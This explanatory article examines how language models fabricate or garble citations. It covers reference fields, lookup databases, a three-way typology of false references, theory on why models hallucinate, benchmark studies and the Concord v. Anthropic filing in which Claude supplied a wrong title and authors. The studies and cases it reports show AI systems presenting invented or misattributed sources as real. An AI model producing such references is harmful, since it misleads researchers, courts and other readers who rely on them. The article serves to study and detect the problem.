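# Fabricated Citations Made from Real Parts: How They Arise, How They Differ and What Stops Them

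## The parts of a citation and the three ways it can be fabricated

A citation briefly describes a source so that a reader can find and check it. A fabricated citation is one whose details, taken together, describe no existing work. People fabricated citations long before computers did. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce fabricated citations to journal articles, books and court cases. Most of these look fine at a glance because they combine real parts, such as a researcher's name, a journal and a plausible volume number.

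A language model is, roughly, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model predicts well how a text continues. Parametric memory is whatever the model can reproduce from those numbers alone. A model relying on parametric memory builds a reference piece by piece, without checking the result against a catalogue. Retrieval means fetching documents or database records and giving them to the model before or while it answers. Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, likens a model without retrieval to a person who must cite papers from memory. Early versions of ChatGPT had no retrieval, but most current systems can search the web.

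### What each part of a reference does

The parts of a reference are called fields. In a reference to a journal article, the authors' names show who gets credit and bears responsibility for the work. The title describes the subject, and because few titles repeat exactly, most people search by title. The journal and year show where and when the work was published. The volume, issue and page numbers locate the article within the journal, so a reader can open volume 12 at page 40 and check whether it is there. The last field is the identifier, a code that points to one record. Publishers assign DOIs (digital object identifiers), PubMed numbers its medical records, and arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, numbers its preprints.

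These fields overlap a good deal. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* treat the journal name, volume, issue and first page as normally enough to identify an article, without its title or author. So different combinations of fields in a genuine reference identify the same work, while those in a fabricated reference identify different works or none.

Citations to court cases have parallel parts. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, 159 F.2d 169 (2d Cir. 1947), the party names serve as the title. "F.2d" is the reporter, the series of books that prints the decisions, here the second series of the *Federal Reporter*. The decision begins on page 169 of volume 159. The brackets hold the court (the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit) and the year, which lawyers use together to judge how much weight the decision carries. The volume, reporter and page identify a case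 much as a DOI identifies a paper. An invented case can therefore be cited with a real volume and page where a different case begins.

A *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examines one AI-generated reference field by field. The supposed article is "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in the 2022 volume of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have both published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, the pages fit the volume, and the DOI starts like the journal's real ones. But the DOI does not resolve, and the article does not exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a study of four models, found the same pattern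 on manual inspection. The models attached real venues to titles those venues never published, and combined surnames from the right field into author lists that match no paper.

### Where a reader can look a reference up

Only a search can expose a combination like that, and no single database holds everything.

Many scholarly publishers register their DOIs with Crossref. Crossref's *Stats Page* (2026) listed 182,452,544 records on 24 April 2026, about 123 million of them for journals. More than 24,000 member organisations deposit most of the records, according to Crossref's *2026 public data file now available*. Members may leave some fields out, so a real article's record can lack its authors or pages, as Crossref's *Field or missing metadata report* shows. A work may have no record at all if its publisher never registered a DOI with Crossref.

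PubMed covers biomedicine and the life sciences. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs it, put its size at more than 37 million citations and abstracts in 2024. A publication has to apply to one of the three databases behind PubMed, and the library decides whether to admit it, so a real article in a small regional journal may well be missing.

OpenAlex, a free index, is broader. It merges Crossref, PubMed, institutional repositories and a catalogue that Microsoft discontinued in 2021, and it held 477 million works by January 2026. Merging these sources also brings in their errors. One example involves Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models. In December 2025, Srivatsa (2025) asked in *Older works referencing newer works*, a thread on OpenAlex's forum, why a 2020 article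 appeared to cite a paper from 2025. The cited paper was *Attention Is All You Need*. Its publisher never gave it a DOI, but a Chinese preprint server had registered eight DOIs, all now dead, for copies of it, and OpenAlex had taken the date from there. Another user in the thread counted fewer than 7,000 citations for the paper in OpenAlex, against more than 200,000 in Google Scholar.

Google Scholar gathers its records by crawling the web. It covers journal and conference papers, theses and preprints. It also covers court opinions, as Park University Library's *Google Scholar* guide notes, but not news articles, book reviews or editorials. Software reads the names and titles off each page, and Google Scholar warns that the software can get them wrong or miss a paper entirely. Google Scholar may also create a stub marked "[CITATION]" when a bibliography lists an item it cannot match to any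 document, as Tay explains. The stub can stand for a real book that exists only in print, or for an article that does not exist.

A search can fail to find a real reference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references by title in OpenAlex and a similar index, Semantic Scholar, and matched 95.1% of them on the first pass. When the team inspected the failures by hand, they usually found that the reference was not to an academic work or that the software had extracted the title incorrectly. Removing the non-academic items and re-extracting titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, before any search of Google Scholar. A failed search is therefore a reason to look further, and for an old book or a report in a less-indexed language it is fairly weak evidence of fabrication.

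### Sorting a false reference

Three questions are enough to sort most false references.

1. Does a work with this title exist? If it does, go to question 2; if it does not, go to question 3.
2. Are the named people its authors? If they are not, the reference is a *misattributed work*. If they are, it points to a real work, though other details may still be wrong.
3. Are the named authors real people who work in the field? If they are, the reference is an *invented work under a real name*. If they are not, it is a *wholly invented source*.

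The table uses the transformer paper as an example. The top row is a real reference, and the other three are invented for illustration.

| Label | Reference |
|---|---|
| TRUE | Vaswani, A., Shazeer, N., Parmar, N., Uszkoreit, J., Jones, L., Gomez, A. N., Kaiser, Ł. and Polosukhin, I. (2017). Attention is all you need. *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* 30, 5998–6008. |
| FALSE: misattributed work | Bahdanau, D., Cho, K. and Bengio, Y. (2017). Attention is all you need. *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* 30, 5998–6008. |
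| FALSE: invented work under a real name | Vaswani, A., Shazeer, N. and Parmar, N. (2018). Recurrence-free attention for low-resource document translation. *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* 31, 4410–4421. |
| FALSE: wholly invented source | Quennerby, L. M. and Ostravik, D. (2018). Recurrence-free attention for low-resource document translation. *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* 31, 4410–4421. |

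Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio are real researchers who proposed an attention mechanism in 2014, so the swap would look natural to someone who half remembers the literature. A search for the title alone would not catch it. The same search would reject both 2018 references but could not tell them apart, because they differ only in their authors.

All three false rows keep a real venue, as fabricated citations usually do even when everything else is made up. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classifies 100 fabricated citations from papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, includes one to an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The authors, article and DOI are invented, but the journal, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, is real. Finding the journal is therefore little evidence that a citation is genuine.

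Misattribution also occurs in published papers. Morley, who works for Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checking, collects examples in *The fake citation landscape*. One paper cites "Functional human beige adipocytes from induced pluripotent stem cells", a real 2017 article in *Diabetes*, but credits it to Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur, who co-authored a 2007 paper in *Cell* on a different subject. Guénantin, Briand, Capel and others wrote the *Diabetes* article.

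Any of the three types can also come with a borrowed identifier, a valid code that leads to a different work from the one described. Morley found one in a reference to an article on thyroid nodules, supposedly from *Cancer Cytopathology* in 2020. The DOI works but opens a different article, and the one on thyroid nodules does not seem to exist. Each false row in the table could likewise carry the arXiv number of an unrelated preprint, and a check that tested only whether the number was valid would pass all three. A check that required a publisher's DOI would make the opposite mistake and reject the true row, because the transformer paper doesn't have one.

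The procedure sometimes requires judgement, for example when a cited title only resembles a real one. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, got an alert that a dental journal had cited one of his papers, but he did not recognise the paper. Naddaf and Quill report that the title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation gave the journal as *Nature* and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A strict title match would classify this as an invented work under his name. The dental journal later corrected the citation to the preprint, which suggests it was a garbled reference to real work.

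Names are also ambiguous, because many researchers share one. Zhao and colleagues linked a name in a reference to an existing researcher only if the citing paper's subject was close to that researcher's work, which is a reasonable way to define "real people in the field". Some papers exist but have fictitious authors. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes AI-generated papers that were published under invented names, have genuine DOIs and are indexed by Google Scholar. A reference that copies such a record correctly is not a fabricated citation, even if the paper has little value.

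### Slips, and real sources that do not support the claim

Wrong details were common in citations before anyone used a chatbot. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Naddaf and Quill that the usual ones are misspelled author names and errors in the year, journal title or DOI. For the transformer paper, *Attention is All you Need* by Vaswani and colleagues, the conference's official record gives pages 5998 to 6008, while the bibliography site Researchr gives 6000 to 6010. Nobody would call either page range a fabrication, because the title and authors still lead to the one work the writer meant.

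That is the practical test for a slip, and it doesn't show whether an author or a language model made the error. One of Morley's examples has the right title and authors but the wrong journal. Under the three questions, it is a faulty reference to a real work. Other schemes classify errors differently. *CiteAudit* (2026), for instance, sorts them by field and counts a dropped co-author as a hallucination.

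A real source can be correctly cited and still not support the sentence it follows. Tay calls this "citation unfaithfulness" and separates it from references to works that do not exist. The term "fabricated citation" does not cover it. Somebody has to read the source to check for this problem, because a bibliographic record can't show whether the source supports the claim.

### False references before AI

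The best-known phantom reference came from a style guide by the publisher Elsevier, which used it to show authors how to format a reference. It cited "The art of writing a scientific article", credited to Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*, dated 2000. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor in Leiden, tried to find the article, partly because Van der Geer looked like the name of a former colleague, John van de Geer, but the article did not exist. A journal with nearly the same title existed, but it had started only in 2002, and Hanraads seemed never to have published anything else. By the three questions, the article is a wholly invented source.

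Even so, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 citations to it in the Web of Science, a commercial citation index. Nearly 90% were in conference papers. The submission template included the phantom as an example reference, and some authors filled in the template without deleting it. However, this does not explain why some papers cited it in their text. Harzing could open 12 of the 20 most-cited papers involved, and eight of them cited the phantom reference to support a specific statement on a quite unrelated subject. By 2019 the count had passed 500, according to Harzing's *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019).

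Copying explains how errors like this spread, and two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a way to measure it. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, looked at about 4,300 citations to a celebrated 1973 physics paper. Of these, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 distinct misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. Two people rarely make the same typing error by chance, so the repeats must mostly be copies from other reference lists. If T is the number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints, then at least T − D of those citers copied. Suppose, generously, that the other D consulted the original. The share of citers who did so is then

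R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

A fuller model, in which people who copy can also add new misprints, gives 0.22. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury's follow-up on twelve papers, concluded that scientists copy about 70 to 90% of citations from other papers' lists.

Critics objected that some misprints are easier to make than others. The reply was that even if 1 in 50 misprints took one particular form, that form should turn up about 4 times in 196, not 78. The inference from copying to not reading is weaker, because a person can read a paper and still paste the reference from somewhere else. The follow-up concedes that nobody can rigorously prove that people who copied a reference hadn't read the paper.

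A copied misprint still refers to a real paper, but copying references can also spread citations to papers that don't exist. Tay traced one non-existent education paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, including some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The citing papers were of such poor quality that Tay was not sure their dates were correct.

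## How a language model puts together a reference that does not exist

People who spread phantom references copied them from somewhere, but a language model working from parametric memory can produce a new one each time someone asks. The parts are so often real because of the way the model generates text.

### One reference, token by token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how probable each possible token is as the next one, given all the text so far. A program then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole reference is the product of these steps:

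P(reference) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

For *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One result was "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", a nonexistent article dated 2010. Niimi traced several parts of the citation to real publications. Nobody recorded the model's probabilities, but the citation's fields suggest roughly how the model produced it.

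1. The authors came first: Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers who published together in 2007, so the first surname made the second more likely. The initials of both are wrong.
2. The year, 2010, is plausible for the topic, although the request was for recent papers.
3. The title opens with "RFM and CLV: Using", exactly like a 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee. The real title continues with "iso-value curves" and the invented one with "customer data", which is a much more ordinary phrase in marketing.
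4. The *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* is a real journal and suits the title.
5. The volume is 12, the issue 1 and the pages 1–10. The journal's volume 9 appeared in 2008, so 12 is about right for 2010.

Each choice fits the topic and the fields already written, but nothing in the procedure requires all the choices to match one record. Even a model that has learned a paper fairly well can get a field wrong. If it gets each of five fields after the authors right nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, the whole reference is correct 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time and mixes correct and incorrect fields the other 41%.

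*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) argues that writing one token at a time does not, at least statistically, cause fabricated references. Any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities, as in the formula above. A model that had learned every record perfectly would therefore produce perfect references one token at a time, so the errors must come from what the model has learned.

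They acknowledge that limits on computation could matter, because a model may start a sentence that has no true ending. The RFM reference reached that point early, since no choice of journal could make it true once it had those authors and that title. The model was also unlikely to stop there, because hardly any training text contains a reference that breaks off halfway with an admission that the writer doesn't know the rest.

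### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's main result about hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, starts from calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in ordinary text.

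They assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, so a model can't work them out from a rule.

Birthdays make a convenient small example. Suppose ten training sentences each give someone's birthday. Four give Einstein's, three give Darwin's, and the other three are about people who appear nowhere else. The share of facts seen exactly once is 3/10. By the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical tool from 1953, that is also roughly the chance that the next birthday sentence will be about somebody new. (With only ten sentences the estimate is crude, but it becomes accurate in large samples.)

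So about 30% of a calibrated model's birthday sentences will be about people missing from its training data. The model has no basis for choosing their dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these sentences will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They looked at generation as a harder version of a yes-or-no task, judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do the yes-or-no task if one labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If no method can separate true unseen birthdays from false ones, this classifier will make many mistakes, and the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus small corrections. For arbitrary facts, the result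 is this bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. Take 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of them about people mentioned once. Then E = 364 and

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ.

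The miscalibration term compares how often the model produces its more probable answers with how often those answers occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this term should be small in a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If the two frequencies differed, scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have made that adjustment. They also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so the bound is fairly tight.

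None of this makes hallucination inevitable, despite the title of the 2024 paper. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it isn't calibrated. Developers train chatbots further after the base stage, which usually makes them less calibrated. Whether this training reduces guessing depends partly on whether its scoring rewards replies of "I don't know".

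Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using simple n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate climbed from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed well below the share of facts seen once, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations. Because the models are so simple, the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate but not how much it contributes in a chatbot.

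### Why references go wrong although they recur

Kalai and Vempala think references differ from the birthdays of obscure people, which may appear only once in the training data. Researchers and universities publicise their papers, so even an uncited article tends to appear on the author's CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Apart from very recent work, few references should appear only once in a large training set, so there is no statistical reason why a model must hallucinate references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, because even a very large model must store much besides article titles in the same parameters.

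Niimi's experiment suggests that, in practice, models need far more than one appearance above the minimum to get a reference right. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to name five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, without searching, and checked all 100 by hand in Google Scholar. Only 15 were completely correct. Another 68 corresponded to a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched nothing.

Niimi then used software that scores text similarity to compare the references that had a real counterpart with the correct records. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a longer analysis of the same 100 references, puts the midpoint of the rise at about 90 citations. Above roughly 1,250 citations, the model reproduced records almost word for word.

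A paper with 90 citations has appeared in 90 reference lists, as well as in CVs and indexes, so the argument about facts seen only once cannot easily explain why the model still garbles it. Limited capacity or imperfect learning is a better explanation. Kalai and colleagues treat this as a separate source of error, in which a model fits its data poorly even though the data contain the answer.

The statistical argument may still hold in part. Many reference lists sit behind paywalls, and developers remove duplicates from training text, so a paper with 90 citations may appear there far fewer than 90 times. Details such as page numbers appear in fewer places than the title does, and for an obscure paper they could be close to unique. Counting how often references occur in a real training set would settle this, but neither Niimi nor Kalai and Vempala did so.

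Niimi's thresholds are rough because they come from one model, one discipline and about 80 references. The model also chose the papers itself, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if someone asked for the details of a particular obscure paper. The prompt required structured data with no explanation. The model could leave a field blank, but it had no natural way to indicate that it had run out of papers.

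A model can also get a reference to a famous paper wrong. For the topic of generative adversarial networks, a method for producing artificial images, GPT-4.1 returned "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Goodfellow and co-authors, in *Communications of the ACM*. Goodfellow's team published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in that journal in 2020. The invented title starts like the 2014 title and ends like that of a survey article, while the journal is from the 2020 reference. The real paper that Niimi matched to the invented reference had over 19,000 citations. The model probably mixed the two famous records because they were so similar that, partway through, the next words could come from either.

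### How often models do this without searching

In elicitation studies, researchers ask models for references and check the results. For one of the largest, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten models on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. None of the models could search. Naser compared each citation with Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored it out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Citations scoring under 80 counted as hallucinated, and the rates ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser left out the largest models and those built for extended reasoning, so the models tested were not the strongest available even when the study appeared.

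Half of Naser's requests for references from memory asked for the most influential papers on a topic ("seminal" work), and half asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 ("recent" work). The hallucination rate was 55.0% for seminal work and 74.1% for recent work. Every model did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. This would be expected if models depend on repetition in their training text, since a new paper has had less time to be cited and discussed, and may have come out after the training data ended.

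But the seminal and recent rates, 55.0% and 74.1%, don't fit the rates for individual models. Across all 69,557 citations, 41.7% counted as hallucinated, and an average of two groups cannot be lower than both. Naser does not discuss the discrepancy, but the appendix offers a probable explanation. In another condition, Naser gave models a list of candidate papers and told them to pick five. Copying from a list is much easier than recall, and the rates for individual models apparently include those answers while the seminal and recent rates don't. The chi-squared statistic that Naser reports for the seminal and recent comparison also supports this explanation. The statistic grows with the number of citations compared, and at those two rates its value fits a sample of about 23,000 citations, far fewer than the full set. If this explanation is right, the individual models' range of 11.4% to 56.8%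 understates how often they hallucinate citations when they rely on memory alone.

The scoring has the opposite effect. More than half of the "hallucinated" citations scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model check 75 of these on the web, it classified 71 as real. Counting the whole band as real lowers the range of hallucination rates to 9.3% to 23.8%. But a real title with the right year and entirely wrong authors scores 60 + 20 = 80 and passes, so some misattributed works count as genuine.

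Naser also concludes that models fabricate citations only when someone asks for citations, because 3,030 answers in a control condition contained none. This is weak evidence, since the models in that condition had instructions not to cite anything.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger benchmark, testing 13 models across 40 areas of computer science. They found that about half of the 331,809 citations they extracted were invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

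Both studies tested two of the same models. One did better in the second study and the other did worse, so the two ranges alone don't show that the second set of models was worse.

| | Naser | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | At least 8 papers, only ones the model is confident exist | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, never an empty list |
| Test of a real reference | Combined score for title, authors and year | Title at least 90% similar to a real one |
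| Other answers in the rate | Apparently, choices from a supplied list | Runs with web search switched on |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 33.5% | 45.8% |

No single correction would make the studies agree. A prompt that forbids declining should raise the fabrication rate, because a model that has run out of papers it can recall must still fill the list. In Naser's study, GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many citations as most of the other models, which may partly explain why so many of its citations were real. Xu and colleagues matched references by title alone, which should lower the rate they measured, since every misattributed work with a correct title passes.

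The effect of search is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues switched it on through an outside service, and it may not have worked as it does in the companies' own products. GPT-5 did worse with search and step-by-step reasoning on (59.0% invalid) than with both off (42.5%). Rates also varied by subject. DeepSeek V3.1's was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in "Other Computer Science", a miscellaneous arXiv category. A percentage from a study like this applies to a particular model and prompt, so it is not much use as a general hallucination rate.

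The effect of recency does appear in both. In Xu and colleagues' data, 27.6% of references dated 2000 were invalid, against 98.8% of those dated 2025. The model supplies the date, and an invented reference can carry any year, so 98.8% isn't the chance that a model will garble a real paper from 2025. Training data for some of the models must also have ended before much of that year's work existed.

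Both studies also found that real references recur more often than invented ones. Xu and colleagues repeated their requests and calculated the share of citations that duplicated an earlier title. For valid references, the average reached 0.58 in the most consistent model. For invalid ones, it did not exceed 0.23 in any model. This fits the account of token-by-token generation. When a model has learned a record well, it assigns most of the probability at each step to that record's next token. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over many plausible continuations, so each run is likely to produce a different reference.

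Naser reports a similar pattern. Of the citations a model gave in at least two of three runs, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. If the figures include answers chosen from a supplied list, they exaggerate the contrast, because models choosing from the same list would naturally repeat themselves.

### What goes on inside the model

Models sometimes decline to name a paper instead of answering. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of the process that determines which happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. They studied features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts. In a conversation, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them.

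When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a real paper by other people, which is a misattributed work in the terms used earlier. A review of the researchers' paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explains that a name like Karpathy's can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the answer. The model then has to write a title, and a famous one from the right field is a likely continuation.

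The researchers could make the model answer questions it had no answer to, or decline questions it could answer, by adjusting these features directly. This is good evidence that the features affect whether the model answers. The researchers claimed only some evidence of this for the Karpathy answer itself, and their method doesn't give a clear picture on many other prompts.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for signs of the error in the references themselves. They collected 108,000 references that nine open models generated without search on 50 computer-science topics. Formatting style made no measurable difference to accuracy, but position in the list did. The first two references were noticeably more accurate, and the error rate jumped at the third and then stayed roughly level. The models seem to use up the papers they recall best almost immediately.

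The team then trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers, in this case whether a field of a reference is wrong. Chen and colleagues trained one probe each for titles, authors, venues, years and DOIs, and tested them on topics they had not seen in training.

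They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong field a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the kind of field it was trained on. On any other kind it scored between 0.46 and 0.59, so a probe that can spot wrong authors is close to guessing when it is tested on journals.

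So this model does not appear to have one general signal that a reference is false. That fits the idea that models assemble references field by field and can get the authors right but the venue wrong. Chen and colleagues also changed the model's accuracy by turning small groups of neurons up or down, which suggests at least some of the activity they found helps cause the errors.

I would be wrong to read this as proof that the error is visible before the model makes it.

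## Real works given the wrong authors or details

A language model can get a reference wrong even when someone gives it a link to the right article. This happened in 2025, in a copyright lawsuit that Concord Music Group and other music publishers had brought against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over. Anthropic's expert, the data scientist Olivia Chen, proposed a margin of error of 25% and cited an article in *The American Statistician* in a footnote.

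### The Concord reference

In *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World printed the lawyers' reference next to the correct one.

| Field | As filed | Real article |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke |
| Title | A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data | Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events (subtitle omitted) |
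| Journal and year | *American Statistician*, 2024 | Same |
| Volume and first page | 78, 437 | Same |
| Link | Correct | Same |

Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained the error to the court in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). A colleague had found the article with a Google search. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, with the wrong title and authors. Fortune (2025) reported that the citation also had the correct volume and page numbers, but the law firm's staff had corrected both before filing.

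The staff had opened the link and read the article without noticing that its title and authors differed from those in the citation. They also missed two smaller errors from the same formatting session. "Computing Necessary Sample Size" had become "Sample Size Estimation", and "Windward Environmental LLC" had become "Lower Windward Environmental LLC".

In Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers asked how Claude could have ignored the details of the linked article. Dukanovic did not say whether Claude had opened the page. The link contains the string "00031305.2024", which combines the journal's ISSN, a serial number that identifies a periodical, with the year. If Claude couldn't open the page, it could have worked out the journal and year from the link, but it would have had to make up the title and authors.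 This explanation fits the errors, though only a record of the conversation could confirm it.

The three questions for sorting false references don't work well here. The first is whether a work with this title exists, and The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Seemingly Nonexistent Citation in Anthropic Expert's Declaration* (2025) that Google found no sign of one. Dutant and Staffel are real philosophers who both work on formal epistemology, which uses mathematical models of knowledge and rational belief, according to King's College London's *Dr Julien Dutant* and Staffel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021). So the questions lead to "invented work under a real name", with a borrowed identifier. But "misattributed work" is the better label, because a person had chosen and read a real article, *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* by McGrath and Burke (2021), and the journal, volume, page and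 link all lead to it. When a title search finds nothing, it is worth opening the link and looking up the volume and page before calling the work invented.

Dukanovic called the error an honest mistake, while the publishers said that Claude had fabricated a nonexistent article. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the reference "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but found the matter less grave than it had first appeared, because a human had found a real article and the link worked. The publishers had asked the court to throw out the expert's whole declaration, citing *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which a Minnesota court excluded an expert's declaration that cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. Van Keulen struck only one paragraph, but said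 the error undermined the credibility of the rest of the declaration.

### How often models get each field wrong

Chen and colleagues, who trained the probes described earlier, also scored each field of their 108,000 references separately, which gives a better idea of how common this pattern is than one court filing can. Software looked up each reference in OpenAlex by its DOI, or by its title if it had no DOI. A different model with web search then rechecked every reference that didn't fully match. Two human annotators reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

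The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the researchers asked for five references at a time.

| Model | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.1 | 9.3 | 32.8 | 25.4 | 22.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.8 | 16.0 | 43.0 | 39.8 | 54.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 57.1 | 19.2 | 51.9 | 38.9 | 27.7 | 5.0 |
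| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 55.2 | 15.5 | 47.3 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 6.8 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 44.8 | 9.6 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 38.6 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 52.7 | 15.4 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 39.8 | 20.4 | 44.1 | 29.0 | 23.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0 | 7.7 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 45.5 | 19.8 | 47.5 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 4.0 |

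Every model did worst on the author field, perhaps partly because it holds several names, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

These figures put a minimum on how often a correct title came with authors that the checkers marked wrong. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 45.8% of titles and 16.0% of author lists right. Even if every correct author list went with a correct title, that leaves

45.8% − 16.0% = 29.8%

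of references with the right title and the wrong authors. The same subtraction gives between 14.3% and 39.7% across the nine models.

However, some of the 29.8% may be incomplete author lists rather than misattributed works. Chen and colleagues labeled the author field only right or wrong, and their paper gives no rule for partial lists. If the checkers marked a list wrong for leaving out one co-author, the share of references crediting the wrong people could be much smaller.

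A second calculation tests whether the fields fail independently. If they did, the share of fully correct references from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would be the product of its five accuracies:

0.458 × 0.160 × 0.430 × 0.398 × 0.549 ≈ 0.7%.

The actual figure was 10.5%, about 15 times higher than independence would predict. In the other eight models, it was at least eight times higher. How the checkers scored partial author lists can't explain this. Even if they had accepted every author list from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, independence would predict only 4.3%, the product of the other four accuracies.

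Correct fields tend to occur together. About two-thirds of this model's references with correct authors were also correct in every other field (10.5/16.0). The model seems to reproduce some records whole and assemble other references from parts.

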